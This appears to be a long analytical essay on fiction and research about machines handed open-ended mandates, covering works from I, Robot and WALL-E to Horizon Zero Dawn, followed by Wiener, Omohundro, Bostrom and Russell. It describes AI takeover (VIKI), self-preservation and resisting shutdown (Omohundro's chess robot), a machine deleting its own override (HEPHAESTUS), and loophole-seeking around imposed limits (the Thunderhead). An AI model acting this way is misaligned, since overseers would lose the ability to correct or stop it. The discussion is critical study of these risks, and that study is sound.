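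Schroeder has discussed a scene from the novel in which a human perceives this for the first time. A character listens to a wave break around a rock. As the wave divides, so does its voice, and each smaller voice cries out in what sounds like delight before it disappears. The designers of the Winds had imagined a technology that would dissolve into everything and investigate it, so a wave on Ventus can know itself as a wave while it lasts, and then as several smaller ones.

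Othman immediately understood Multivac's wish to die because people sometimes want the same thing, but a thalient machine might want something that people have no word for. It might also misunderstand an order even though its loyalties had not changed.

If settlers on Ventus told a Wind to protect a stream and then dammed it to drive a mill, they would still think of it as the same stream. A Wind that had worked out for itself where one thing ends and another begins might think of the stream as a particular pattern of flow, which the dam destroys, and so break the dam in order to obey. Fixed definitions, the remedy for the two Georges, would not help much until someone learned how the Wind divides up the world, because the settlers would have to write them in the same words that the Wind understands differently.

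Offering a better successor might expose a smoke machine that was trying to survive, but it wouldn't settle much about the Winds either. A Wind could refuse because it wanted to survive, or because it didn't agree that the successor was doing the same job.

Watts's gel, by contrast, speaks in scraps of human conversation. Rowan trusts it partly because it sounds familiar, but the gel itself is quite unlike us. Schroeder prefers machines that don't imitate people, and in his novel thalience is both a goal and an explanation of what went wrong.

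The idea calls for caution for two reasons. First, the independence can never be complete, because someone has to build the first robot and decide what it will be curious about. Second, a mind that owes nothing to human ideas has no particular reason to care about human beings. The settlers on Ventus have lived with the consequences for generations, and if the voice of nature there is truly its own, they have to hope it will be friendly to them.

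### "You toxify your Earth"

Alex Proyas's film *I, Robot* grew out of an unrelated script called *Hardwired* and takes Asimov's title, his Three Laws and a few of his characters. It is set in Chicago in 2035, where household robots are common. The central computer, VIKI, speaks to people in terms they understand perfectly. VIKI runs the headquarters of the company that makes the robots, and the newest model receives its updates through a permanent connection to VIKI.

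VIKI uses this connection to take control of the new robots. They destroy the older models, order people off the streets and attack those who resist. When Detective Del Spooner and the film's version of Susan Calvin confront it, VIKI explains that its understanding of the Three Laws has evolved. It says that people gave robots the task of keeping them safe, yet they wage wars, "toxify" their Earth and "pursue ever more imaginative means of self-destruction". It concludes that people can't be trusted with their own survival, and that some must die and the rest must give up some freedom so that humanity can continue.

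The Machines in "The Evitable Conflict" also go from protecting "a human being" to protecting "humanity", but they worry about what people will do to them. VIKI fears that people will harm themselves, which gives it a reason to restrain everyone, including people who have never thought of opposing it.

Another difference is that Asimov's Machines can cite their record as evidence, while VIKI has only a prediction. VIKI accuses people of poisoning the Earth but never mentions a plan to clean it up, and a curfew will not make the air or water less toxic. It uses the pollution only to argue that people have lost the right to decide, but even if the accusation is true, it doesn't follow that VIKI would do better.

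Asimov's Calvin welcomes the Machines' rule, but the film's Calvin helps to destroy VIKI. One reason is that VIKI's methods are much more brutal. Another is that Asimov's Machines work almost unnoticed, while VIKI puts robots on every street, so people can see that something is wrong without having to work it out, and can fight back.

### The robot that is free to disobey

Spooner had distrusted robots long before this, because of a road accident that trapped him and a twelve-year-old girl in two sinking cars. A passing robot calculated that he had a 45 per cent chance of survival and she had 11 per cent, and it saved him although he shouted at it to save her. It could rescue only one person, and it followed the Laws by choosing the likelier survivor, with no computer controlling it and no theory about humanity. VIKI weighs lives in the same way for the whole species, but in an emergency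 that it creates itself.

In the film, the Laws themselves are not always at fault. When the new robots come to destroy a store of obsolete ones and find Spooner there, the old robots try to defend him. They have the same Laws but no connection to VIKI, and they still take "a human being" to mean the individual in front of them.

People can stop VIKI only because its creator, Alfred Lanning, prepared for it. VIKI was watching Lanning too closely for him to warn anyone, so he built a robot called Sonny that has the Three Laws but can choose to break them. He then made Sonny promise to kill him, knowing that his death would bring Spooner to investigate. Sonny pretends to side with VIKI, then helps Spooner and Calvin destroy VIKI by injecting microscopic machines into its brain. Sonny says he can follow VIKI's logic but that it seems "too heartless". The other new robots become harmless again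 as soon as VIKI is gone.

In *I, Robot*, Sonny, the robot that no law can bind, turns out to be the safe one. That is an odd lesson for engineers, since the freedom that lets him reject VIKI's reasoning would also let him accept it. The audience trusts him because he is likeable and makes good choices, but nobody in the film can check that the next robot like him would choose equally well.

### The autopilot that obeys too long

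Andrew Stanton's *WALL-E*, an animated film from Pixar, contrasts obedience and disobedience in two robots. In the twenty-second century, a company called Buy n Large has covered the Earth with its customers' rubbish. It sends people on luxury spaceships for a planned five-year cruise while robots clean up. The cleaning fails, and some seven hundred years later the passengers' descendants are still aboard a ship called the *Axiom*, so used to floating chairs and constant service that they have almost forgotten how to walk.

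The ship's autopilot, AUTO, keeps them there. Early in the voyage, the head of Buy n Large secretly told the autopilots that the Earth had become too toxic to save and that they should take control of everything and not return. This was a reasonable precaution at the time, and AUTO follows it exactly. When the captain holds up evidence that plants can grow on Earth again, AUTO calls it "irrelevant".

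AUTO keeps the ship away from Earth because it is following an order that has gone out of date. The man who gave the order had a reason for it, but he didn't include the reason in the command or set a date for reviewing it. An order not to return until plants could grow would have brought the ship home. AUTO doesn't carry out its order to excess, as Goethe's broom does, or stretch the meaning of any word in it, and nothing in the film suggests that it enjoys power or fears being switched off.

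The company had already built a test of that kind. The *Axiom* still sends robot probes to Earth to look for plants, and a machine on board will take the ship home once someone places a living plant inside the machine. Nobody cancelled either arrangement when the secret order went out. The order and the test didn't conflict for centuries because the probes found nothing. When a probe called EVE brings back a seedling, AUTO has another robot steal it.

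AUTO has a manual switch, so the passengers could have stopped it at any time, but they didn't know about the order and saw no reason to want control. The captain learns what Earth is by asking the ship's computer, and then has to get out of his chair and stay on his feet to reach the switch. AUTO tells him that people will survive on the *Axiom*, which is true. He answers that he wants to live, not just survive. Forster's people were just as dependent on their machine, but they had no switch and nobody wanted to use one.

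### The rubbish robot that exceeds its job

WALL-E is the last working robot of the thousands that Buy n Large left behind. He still does his job every day, crushing rubbish into cubes and stacking them. But he has begun to keep things he likes, such as lighters, a Rubik's cube and an old video of the musical *Hello, Dolly!*, from which he has learned that people in love hold hands. He finds the seedling while collecting and plants it in a boot. When EVE takes it and leaves, he clings to the outside of her ship because he doesn't want to lose her.

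These wants are his own, and they are why people get home. A robot that stuck to its job would have had no use for a plant, and the work has achieved very little in seven centuries. In the older stories a machine's private aims usually lead to a threat or an escape, but here they lead to a rescue, and the villain is the machine that follows its orders. Stanton said in interviews when the film came out that his theme was irrational love overcoming programming.

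The film shows what WALL-E would be without his private interests. AUTO crushes him, and EVE repairs him with spare parts back on Earth. At first he doesn't recognize her and starts compacting the treasures he has spent centuries collecting, which is what his makers wanted from him. He then recovers his memory, which audiences take as a happy ending even though he no longer works as his original order requires.

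WALL-E's wishes help humanity by luck, so his story doesn't show that machines should generally act on their own wishes. He wants company, and the robot he wants it from happens to be looking for plants. He doesn't set out to save humanity and hardly seems to know that it needs saving. If he had loved the quiet, empty Earth instead, he would have had every reason to throw away the boot with the plant in it.

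AUTO is also far more powerful than WALL-E. WALL-E can crush a cubic foot or so of rubbish and cut things with a small laser. If he goes beyond his job and gets it wrong, he breaks something. AUTO controls the air, food and course of a ship full of people, so even a small mistake affects everyone aboard. A person could sensibly welcome initiative in a rubbish robot and still want an autopilot that does nothing without permission. The flaw in AUTO's order was that it left no living person with the right to give that permission.

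### The company that sold both the problem and the remedy

In *WALL-E*, Buy n Large sold the goods that became the rubbish, then the robots to clear it up, and then the cruise for people to take in the meantime. When the clean-up failed, its chief executive decided for everyone that they would not return to Earth. In other stories, the machines get their orders from survivors or officials who at least regret what has happened. Buy n Large treats the ruin as another chance to sell services, which gives it a strong incentive to make leaving comfortable and let someone else do the repairs.

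Critics disagreed about what this company stands for. In his *New York Times* review (2008), A. O. Scott blamed an economy devoted to making and consuming ever more things, but noted that some of those things turn out to be precious. WALL-E himself is a Buy n Large product. Christopher Todd Anderson developed a similar point in *Post-Apocalyptic Nostalgia* (2012), an article on the film's ambivalence about manufactured goods. The film presents garbage in bulk as disgusting but treats single objects tenderly, and often the only difference is that WALL-E has picked one of them up.

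Some American conservatives disliked the film because they saw it as an attack on business. Patrick Ford replied in *The American Conservative* (2008) that they had missed its sympathy with their own views. He argued that the damage came from big business and big government being too closely tied, supplying people with everything and making them dependent. The film offers some support for this, since the head of Buy n Large addresses the world from a lectern like an American president's. No separate government was left to make the company stop selling or to tell AUTO that its order had lapsed.

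Ford's reading explains the passengers' helplessness better than it explains the rubbish, which came from things customers bought willingly. Scott's explains the rubbish but is less help with why nobody came home. Disney, which owns Pixar, sold plastic WALL-E toys to go with the film, and Stanton played down its politics. He said he had started with the idea of a last robot left on Earth, needed a reason for the planet to be empty, and had no ecological message to push.

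## Machines that repair the climate, 2016 to 2026

The company in *WALL-E* damages the planet and then sells the repair. The order is reversed in *Horizon Zero Dawn* (2017), a video game by the Dutch studio Guerrilla Games, where a company's first robots help repair the climate and its later ones eat every living thing on the planet. Before they die, people build an artificial intelligence to bring life back, but centuries later that repair also goes wrong, for a different reason.

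Players begin long after these events, as Aloy, a young hunter in the thirty-first century. Small tribes now live in what used to be the American West, among machines shaped like horses, buffalo and tyrannosaurs. Aloy works out the past from recordings in the ruins, and some of the most important facts emerge only in the sequel, *Horizon Forbidden West* (2022).

### Robots that eat in emergencies

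In the game's history, warming melts the polar ice by the middle of this century and submerges part of New Zealand. Elisabet Sobeck, a roboticist at Faro Automated Solutions, designs machines that clean the air, soil and sea. *Imaginarios ecodistópicos para un postantropoceno* (Vera Campillay, 2026) lists the recovery of the Amazon among their successes. This first handover works, and nothing in the game suggests that the machines exceeded their orders.

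Her employer, Ted Faro, then finds that weapons pay better. Sobeck leaves, and the company launches the Chariot line of combat robots. *Horizon Zero Dawn and Horizon Forbidden West* (Bosman and van Wieringen, 2023) describes them as machines that act as a collective, build more of themselves and can use living matter as backup fuel. In 2064 a swarm of them stops obeying people. The characters call it a glitch and never find a fuller explanation.

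*By Your Powers Combined* (Medrala, 2020) quotes the argument in which Sobeck tells Faro how serious the situation is. Faro insists that the robots are peacekeepers, that they eat biomass only "in emergencies", and that they make new robots only in limited numbers. But these limits do little once the robots stop obeying their owners, because a swarm that has cut itself off from its suppliers is always in an emergency.

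The swarm has stopped following orders altogether, so this is neither overfulfilment nor reinterpretation. It has lost its purpose, which was to fight its makers' wars, but it still pursues the instrumental goals of refuelling and copying itself.

Nobody, including the company, can get past the robots' encryption to switch them off. In a briefing that Vera Campillay quotes from the game's Spanish version, a general says that breaking the code would take half a century and that people have sixteen months at most.

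### A guardian with no one to guard it

Sobeck bases her plan, Project Zero Dawn, on those two numbers. Breaking the code will take until decades after the last person has died, so a machine will have to do it. The machine will then shut down the dormant swarm, clean the planet, and grow plants, animals and people from frozen stocks. The army tells the public that Zero Dawn is a secret weapon, and millions of people die fighting to give the project more time, though it can't save them.

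Sobeck calls the machine GAIA, and in the Spanish briefing she describes it as an immortal guardian dedicated to bringing back life. That mandate is open-ended. The system has to work without human intervention because no humans will be left (Blizzard Watch, 2022). In most of the earlier stories, people give up control through carelessness, fear or convenience. Sobeck has no choice, so she and her colleagues try to build checks into the machine.

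They divide the work among nine subordinate functions, with GAIA above them to weigh one task against another. One of the nine, HADES, takes apart any biosphere GAIA produces that can't sustain life, so that GAIA can start again. Giving this job to a separate program makes sense, since a program designed to protect life might keep trying to save a hopeless planet. According to Horizon Wiki, a fan-written encyclopedia of the games, HADES dismantled failed biospheres in 2154, 2161 and 2168, and GAIA's fourth attempt succeeded.

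GAIA also has an off switch, which Sobeck added at GAIA's own request, according to Game Rant. Unlike the smoke machine, GAIA cares about living things, and it apparently accepts that its judgement could fail them. For most of its working life, however, nobody alive knows the switch exists.

### The man who kept a key

Faro interferes with the plan before GAIA's work has properly begun. One of the functions, APOLLO, holds the knowledge of the old world and is supposed to teach it to the new one. Samina Ebadji, who designed it, collected about 180 million entries in four languages and arranged them as lessons, starting at kindergarten level.

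Faro decides that this knowledge ruined people in the first place. In the speech that TV Tropes transcribes, he tells the project's leaders that he keeps thinking about the innocent people who will come after them, and that knowledge would be "a disease" to those people rather than a gift. Ebadji reminds him that APOLLO has more than three thousand failsafe conditions, but they don't stop Faro, who has a level of access the leaders have never heard of. He erases APOLLO and then kills all the leaders.

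Faro badly needed to stop his war robots but had left himself no way into them, though he had kept one into the project meant to make up for them. The game's two disasters therefore support opposite conclusions about control. People die in the first because nobody can override the robots. In the second, a new generation grows up ignorant because Faro could still override the project. Sledge locked everyone out of the humanoids because he feared someone like Faro.

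Because APOLLO was lost, the new people never get past the elementary lessons. One tribe, the Nora, worships the voice of an automatic door as a goddess. According to Horizon Wiki, GAIA can't correct them because its high-level directives forbid it to speak directly to the tribes. Sobeck's team had expected educated people to inherit the planet. Such people might in time have learned to supervise the machines, but the tribes hunt the machines for spare parts.

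### A signal from outside

The system works for centuries. Then, about twenty years before Aloy's story, a signal of unknown origin reaches GAIA and turns its functions into separate minds. One of them, HADES, tries to take over and wipe out life. GAIA blows up its own reactor to prevent this, but HADES releases a virus that lets all nine functions escape. Before the explosion, GAIA orders the creation of Aloy, a clone of Sobeck whose genes will open the old doors.

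The functions behave very differently once they are free.

| Function | Its job under GAIA | After the signal |
|---|---|---|
| HADES | Undo failed attempts | Tries to destroy a successful one |
| HEPHAESTUS | Design, build and maintain the machines | Builds machines that kill people |
| DEMETER | Bring back plants | Scatters metal flowers with poems in their code |
| AETHER | Clean and steady the atmosphere | Hides in a ruined museum of aircraft |
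| POSEIDON | Clean the water | Shuts itself away in the ruins of Las Vegas |
| MINERVA | Break the swarm's codes and broadcast them | Hides until Aloy persuades it to rejoin GAIA |
| ARTEMIS and ELEUTHIA | Bring back animals and people | Fall into the hands of returning colonists |
| APOLLO | Keep and teach human knowledge | Its archive is already gone |

Something other than their orders caused the break. HADES had obeyed its instructions three times and then left the fourth biosphere alone for more than eight hundred years, so the wording evidently didn't compel it to destroy a healthy planet. Sony's plot summary, PlayStation's *Horizon Zero Dawn*, attributes the break to the signal, which SF Encyclopedia's *Horizon Zero Dawn* calls a cyber-attack. Bosman and van Wieringen instead write that HADES malfunctions and destroys every version of the Earth that GAIA creates, successful or not.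 That would put the fault in HADES itself, but it is hard to reconcile with the centuries in which HADES did nothing.

The sequel identifies the attacker as Nemesis, another artificial intelligence, made by rich colonists who left for the star Sirius before the Earth died. It turned on them and attacked Earth so that they would have no living planet to flee to. According to Horizon Wiki's *Extinction Signal*, the signal was meant to wake only HADES and affected the other eight by accident.

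Each function's behavior after it is freed still comes largely from its old job. HADES was ordered, roughly, to undo the attempt if it had failed, and after the signal it acts as if that condition were missing. HEPHAESTUS was responsible for the machines, which people were breaking up for parts. It concludes that people threaten the machines and the biosphere, and sets out to reduce the human population. When GAIA was in charge, it weighed the safety of the machines against the lives of the people they served. On its own, HEPHAESTUS has little reason to put people first, and like the smoke machine it protects itself from interference. By the sequel it has deleted the override from its own code, although GAIA had asked for one.

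The designers also made the attack easier than necessary. Like AUTO's order never to return to Earth, HADES was a sensible precaution with no expiry date. It was useful only while an attempt to restore life could still fail. Once forests and people had survived for a few centuries, GAIA no longer needed a program that could exterminate them, but nobody had told GAIA to remove it. In the sequel, another character assures Aloy that the signal can't harm a copy of GAIA that doesn't contain HADES.

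### Putting the pieces back

GAIA's death saves the planet from HADES, but it also leaves the remaining machines uncoordinated, and the planet slowly starts to die. Six months after Aloy defeats HADES, storms are getting worse and plants are turning poisonous. Campbell's machine left its people to fend for themselves for their own good, but people on Aloy's Earth depend on machines for air, which they can't learn to make.

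So Aloy tries to restore GAIA rather than free humanity from the machines. She finds a backup that Faro had missed and goes after the missing functions to reconnect them to it. DEMETER, POSEIDON and AETHER, which Horizon Wiki describes as "lost and scared", come without resistance. HEPHAESTUS fights, escapes and is still loose at the end. The new GAIA thinks it can stabilize the biosphere within a year without HEPHAESTUS.

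Aloy also resents the role GAIA chose for her. When she learns that she is a clone, she says, "I'm not a person, I'm an instrument." She has a point, since GAIA created a child to repair a machine and had no way of asking her. This may be the closest GAIA itself comes to exceeding its mandate. Bringing back the human species was one of its tasks, but creating a particular person to do a particular job goes further, even if it saves everyone.

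### The wrong apocalypse

Critics have written a good deal about the first game, much of it about what kind of environmental story it tells. Condis (2020) makes the best-known complaint in *Sorry, Wrong Apocalypse*. She admires the plot but thinks the gameplay works against it.

She reads the plot as an argument about ecomodernism, the view that people should reduce their impact on nature through technologies such as nuclear power and intensive farming. Its opponents say this treats the symptoms but leaves the economy that causes them unchanged. In her reading, the plot supports their criticism. Sobeck's robots cure the pollution and the warming, but the company that owns them needs to keep making money, so it turns the technology into weapons.

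But players spend most of their time fighting. Condis recalls listening to a scientist's last recording when a group of enemies attacked and drowned it out. She borrows the scholar Rob Nixon's term "slow violence", which means harm that builds up gradually and out of sight, as climate change does. An action game needs an enemy that Aloy can shoot, so killer robots replace the slow damage and the economic habits behind it. Condis prefers *Heaven's Vault* (2019), in which an archaeologist translates ancient inscriptions and learns that a buried starship has been draining the air and water from her world for thousands of years.

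Condis's charge is stronger than she makes it, because in *Horizon Zero Dawn* technology repairs the climate fairly quickly, and then something else kills everyone. A player could reasonably conclude that global warming is the easy part. The sequel, which appeared two years after her article, does centre on a slow ecological failure, but Aloy deals with it by fighting her way to the missing parts. However, Condis bases her argument on the game's design and her own play, and offers no evidence about what other players took from it. The robots are also more than a substitute for climate change, because the game is at least as much about what happens when people hand a planet to machines.

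Andrei Nae, whom Bosman and van Wieringen quote, finds a similar contradiction in the game's economics. The story condemns a company for turning everything into profit, while the player strips plants and machines for materials to make better weapons.

Medrala objects on political grounds that the game treats the death of nearly everyone as unavoidable and leaves the future to a small group of experts, whose leader then returns as a clone with unique access to every locked door. Medrala adds that the game implies Faro's technology would have been fine under better management, and ignores what it took to build. The criticism of the lone hero is fair, and it also applies to the machines. A system that only one person's genes can open is safe from most intruders, but a single arrow could have killed the clone and ended the new world's only chance of repairing the system.

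Other critics are more hopeful. Ecofeminists connect the domination of nature with the domination of women. Lauren Woolbright's *Ecofeminism and Gaia Theory in Horizon Zero Dawn* (2018) argues that Aloy is an ecofeminist heroine whose methods include care for others as well as violence. GAIA, a second female figure, is named after James Lovelock's theory that living things help keep the Earth habitable. Woolbright finds that the game sets nature against technology while showing the two as deeply intertwined. Some of the machines Aloy kills, for example, are there to keep the soil and water clean.

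In Vera Campillay's post-human reading, people are no longer at the centre of the world. GAIA rebuilds the Earth from its own perspective and with the materials it has, using robots where it has no animals to restore. Humans become one species among many. She sees this as a future without capitalism or social class, which is hard to reconcile with the game's tribes. The Carja have a king, and a previous king sacrificed people to the sun, while the Oseram treat women as property. GAIA restored the biosphere, but it had no function for making people just, and Faro had destroyed the function that might have taught them history.

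### A ruler that may not decide who dies

GAIA leaves people alone because its directives require it to. In Neal Shusterman's young adult trilogy, *Scythe* (2016), *Thunderhead* (2018) and *The Toll* (2019), a machine called the Thunderhead governs everyone but must keep out of one field. It grew out of the computing cloud and has solved climate change, hunger and disease. It is much more talkative than GAIA and answers anyone who wants to talk to it. It sums up its very open-ended mandate as "I serve humankind".

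Nobody dies of age or illness, and doctors can revive accident victims, so human officials called scythes kill a certain number of people every year to limit population growth. The law forbids the Thunderhead from taking any part in this, or even speaking to a scythe, because people wanted humans to bear the responsibility for killing.

The arrangement works badly. A scythe named Goddard, who enjoys killing, gathers followers and wants to abolish the limits on how many people he may kill. The Thunderhead sees all of it but can't intervene directly, so it looks for gaps in the rule. When it learns of a plot against two honourable scythes, it can't warn them, but it can arrange for a young man called Greyson Tolliver, who is free to act, to hear about it. This is a kind of reinterpretation, because the Thunderhead keeps the ban but decides that "taking part" doesn't cover letting someone else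 find out.

Later Goddard sinks the island where the scythes have their government. The Thunderhead obeys the law and only watches. Afterwards it stops talking to everyone except Greyson, by applying an existing rule against speaking to troublemakers, but keeps running the power and the food supply. In the last book it sends ships full of people to settle other planets, something the scythes had secretly prevented for generations. A device left by the first scythes brings back natural disease, so people no longer need anyone to choose who dies.

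Shusterman shows readers the Thunderhead's private thoughts, so they know that it is kind and can easily conclude that it should have had the scythes' job too. It does everything else better than people do, and the only corrupt part of life is the one people kept for themselves. But the people who wrote the law could not see those thoughts. Like Byerley, they had a machine with an excellent record and motives nobody could inspect, and they kept back the one decision in which a mistake would have been hardest to forgive. If the Thunderhead had been as ruthless as VIKI, the same law might have saved a great many lives.

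It is also a rare example of a machine that obeys a limit even when breaking that limit would clearly do good. This is frustrating to read about, but a limit that the machine obeyed only when it agreed would not restrain a machine that had gone wrong.

### Robots that leave

In Becky Chambers's novella *A Psalm for the Wild-Built* (2021), nobody hands the world over to machines. People on a moon called Panga once ran their factories on oil and robot labour and were depleting the moon. Then the robots became conscious, for reasons nobody knows. People offered to make them free citizens, but the robots politely declined because they had only ever known things that people had designed and wanted to see "that which has no design". They walked into the wilderness, and people promised not to follow.

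People then repaired the damage themselves. They gave up oil, built things to last or to rot, and left half of the land to other species. The story begins some two hundred years later, when life is comfortable and nobody alive has seen a robot.

These robots have wants that are fully their own, since nobody ordered them to leave the factories and watch trees grow. Their wants harm no one, which is unusual in this history. The robots also accept death. When the original robots broke down, others built new individuals from the parts instead of repairing the old ones forever, because everything else in the forest dies too.

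One of the robots, Mosscap, comes back to see how people are getting on and meets Dex, a monk who travels from village to village serving tea and listening to people's troubles. Mosscap wants to ask people what they need, which the humanoids never asked because they thought they already knew. Dex, who has everything and is still unhappy, can't answer.

Chambers makes the repair look easier than it would be. Most of it happened long before the book opens, so she never has to show who lost a job when the factories closed, or how people who disagreed about oil came to share a moon. Her answer to the usual plot works better as a reminder than as a plan. It suggests that people who can make the sacrifices that repair requires may not need a machine.

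### Rivers with a vote

Ruthanna Emrys's novel *A Half-Built Garden* (2022) does show the arguments. It takes place in 2083, when communities organised by watershed have taken over much of the work of governments and pushed the big corporations out to artificial islands. The communities are still repairing the climate. Judy Wallach-Stevens, who lives near the Chesapeake Bay, goes out one night to investigate strange readings in the water and finds an alien spaceship.

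People in the watersheds make decisions in long online discussions. Software gives more weight to contributions that fit the values the community has agreed on, and it also represents things that can't speak for themselves, such as rivers. In an invented example, sixty people argue for a dam because it will provide cheap power, and forty argue against it because fish have to get upstream. If the community has declared that healthy rivers count twice as much as cheap power, the forty opponents might count as eighty, and the dam would lose.

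The software in the novel only weighs discussions, one after another. It has no mandate to restore the bay and doesn't build or demolish anything, and people can change the values or walk away from the screen. This is a much smaller handover than Sobeck's, but whoever can alter the weights can still alter the decision. If someone secretly reduced the river's weight from two to one, the dam would win by sixty to forty without anyone having to argue for it. In the novel, tampering disrupts the network just when the people of the watershed most need to think together.

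The offer to take over comes from the aliens instead. They believe that every technological species ruins its planet and has to leave, as they did, and they have come to rescue humanity before it is too late. Like Williamson's humanoids, they mean well and don't at first consider that people might refuse. Judy and her neighbours do refuse, because they have already begun to repair the Earth and want to finish. Their position is stronger than Underhill's because they can point to the cleaner water. They also have to persuade other people, since NASA and the corporations have their own reasons for wanting to leave Earth.

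### A figure of speech

The television series *Mrs. Davis* (2023), by Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof, is a comedy that barely deals with the environment, but its machine has a very strange mandate. Almost everyone on Earth wears an earpiece and takes advice from an app called Mrs. Davis. The app sends Simone, a nun who hates it, to find the Holy Grail, and promises to shut itself down if she succeeds.

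Viewers learn why in the last episode. A programmer had designed the app for a chain of chicken restaurants, whose brief described complete customer satisfaction as its holy grail. The chain turned the app down, and she released it without removing every trace of the brief, so Mrs. Davis has been pursuing a marketing phrase as if it referred to an object.

The order is harmless, and so is the metaphor to anyone who recognises it as a metaphor. Harriman's robots discussed a more serious question, the meaning of "human". Mrs. Davis also keeps its promise and shuts down when Simone asks, although most people want it to stay. The people in "Autofac" never found out whether their machines would do the same.

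### After the masters

In two recent novels, the trouble no longer comes from a single powerful machine with an ambitious order. In Adrian Tchaikovsky's *Service Model* (2024), a robot valet called Charles cuts his master's throat while shaving him and can find no reason for it. He reports the fault and sets off to be examined, hoping for a new position afterwards.

Outside the house, civilisation has already collapsed. At the repair centre, robots stand in a queue that doesn't move, because the procedure requires a human and none is available. In a library, robots preserve human knowledge in a form that nobody can use. Charles used to check every day on travel plans for a master who never went anywhere. Nearly all of these machines have limited tasks and carry them out exactly, as Aldiss's field-minder did. People had replaced one another with robots, job by job, and kept nobody to notice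 whether the system as a whole still worked.

Charles's companion, the Wonk, is convinced that a virus has given Charles free will, which he courteously denies. The killing eventually turns out to have been caused by another machine, a judicial system that now calls itself God, so the cause lies outside Charles's own orders, as it did for GAIA's functions. Tchaikovsky changes the plot so that the world falls apart because people have handed machines the work of running it and stopped paying attention, rather than being wrecked first and then handed over for repair.

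In Ray Nayler's *Where the Axe Is Buried* (2025), the countries of Western Europe have replaced human government with artificial prime ministers, which are supposed to be more efficient, objective and peaceful. The president of the Federation, to the east, stays in power by moving his mind into one new body after another. One of the artificial prime ministers starts to malfunction at about the time a plot against the president begins.

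Calvin told Byerley that the alternative to the Machines was chance and the rule of the strongest. Nayler places that alternative next to the machine-governed West, in a Federation ruled by a dictator who can't die. The comparison makes machine government look attractive, though it remains unaccountable. People in the Federation can't remove their president, and people in the West have handed their decisions to minds they aren't able to judge. The Federation has exiled Zoya Velikanova, an elderly dissident, to a cabin in the northern forest for writing a book called *The Forever Argument*.

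## From plot to argument, 1960 to 2026

Nayler and the other novelists could decide how their machines behaved. Since 1960, several researchers have argued that real machines would behave in much the same way if people gave them enough power and the wrong kind of order. They often explain this argument with folk tales and films, but a reader can test its premises without believing any of the stories.

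### Wiener's bottles and wishes

The mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. Many people had used that belief to dismiss Samuel Butler's prediction that machines might take control of humanity. But after ten to twenty hours of practice, checkers programs that learned from their games could already beat their programmers.

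Wiener worried about the speed of machines as much as their cleverness. A fast machine may finish its task long before anyone understands what it was doing, just as a driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even if the brakes work. People therefore need both an off switch and a way to know in time that they should use it. Wiener compared people without that knowledge to patients whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because they can't feel the position of their legs.

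Wiener's example of an open-ended mandate is a bottle factory run for maximum productivity. Its owner may go bankrupt, with a huge stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also pointed out that the sorcerer's apprentice might drown if he had to search his master's library for the right spell.

Wiener described the apprentice's story as one of many in which magic follows instructions literally. In another, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man uses a talisman to wish for £200. Soon afterwards, an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed his son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The wish named an exact sum, so it had a stopping point, but it did not limit how the money could be obtained. Wiener's third tale, about the fisherman and the genie in the *Arabian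 Nights*, fits this pattern less well. The genie has vowed to kill the man who frees it, so the danger comes from malice rather than a badly worded order.

Wiener also thought that learning machines might one day decide when to launch missiles. Fighting enough real wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity, so they would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game left out something the country cared about, the machine might choose a strategy that won on points but destroyed the country. He wrote that people should make sure the purpose they give a machine is "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

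He limited this warning to machines that people can't effectively interfere with once they are running, because the action is too fast or can't be undone. He didn't suggest that a machine might try to prevent interference.

### Chess robots and paperclips

Stephen Omohundro, an American computer scientist, added that step in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argues that without special precautions, even a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them.

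The robot's goal is to play good chess, and it can't play when it is off. Staying on therefore helps it reach its goal, so it will try to stay on if it can work this out and act on it. It also has reason to protect the goal itself. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, the robot would resist an attempt to make it play checkers too, because it would then play less chess. Williamson's humanoids also protect their directive because Sledge designed them to, whereas Omohundro expects this behavior from robots whose designers never considered it.

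Omohundro had hoped that people would respond to his argument by working on safe designs. Instead, he recalls in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), some audience members stood up, red in the face, and screamed. He adds that his nine-year-old nephew has no trouble following the argument.

However, the argument assumes that the robot cares only about chess. A sceptical blog post, Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), restates Omohundro's claim as the view that for such systems the goal always justifies the means. That needn't be true of a machine with several goals, as Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank illustrates.

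Even some machines with a single goal would lack the drives. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives the example of a machine whose goal is to use as few resources as possible. It also suggests that if two machines had the same goal, the weaker one might destroy itself to make way for the stronger.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, made the argument more general. He claimed that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a machine wouldn't become kind merely by becoming clever. He also claimed that very different final goals lead to the same instrumental ones, such as staying in existence, keeping the final goal unchanged, improving one's own mind and gathering resources. His best-known example is a machine that runs a factory and aims to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into paperclips, and then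 as much of the universe as it can reach.

### Oceans without acid, air without oxygen

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, applied the argument to repairing the planet. In *The promises and perils of AI*, Pomeroy asks him whether people will one day tell machines to fix climate change and find the job done six months later. Russell answers with the example of ocean acidification, one part of the problem. A machine might find a chemical reaction that fixes it very efficiently but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, killing everyone over several hours.

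People could add an instruction to leave the oxygen alone, but the next reaction might poison the fish, and the one after that might kill the seaweed. In the version of this interview in the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022), Russell ends the list with "on and on and on". His point is that people can't list in advance everything they would want a machine to spare, so it doesn't matter that he doesn't specify the reaction. Human helpers manage without such a list. If someone asks for a coffee and the Paris hotel charges thirteen euros a cup, a sensible person comes back and checks before buying it.

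Russell gave another climate example on BBC radio, reported in Wells's *Could asking A.I. the wrong question lead to humanity's downfall?* In it, a future system has to return carbon dioxide to its pre-industrial level and works out that the easiest way is to get rid of all the people. If its makers forbid it to kill anyone, it might persuade people to have fewer children until nobody is left.

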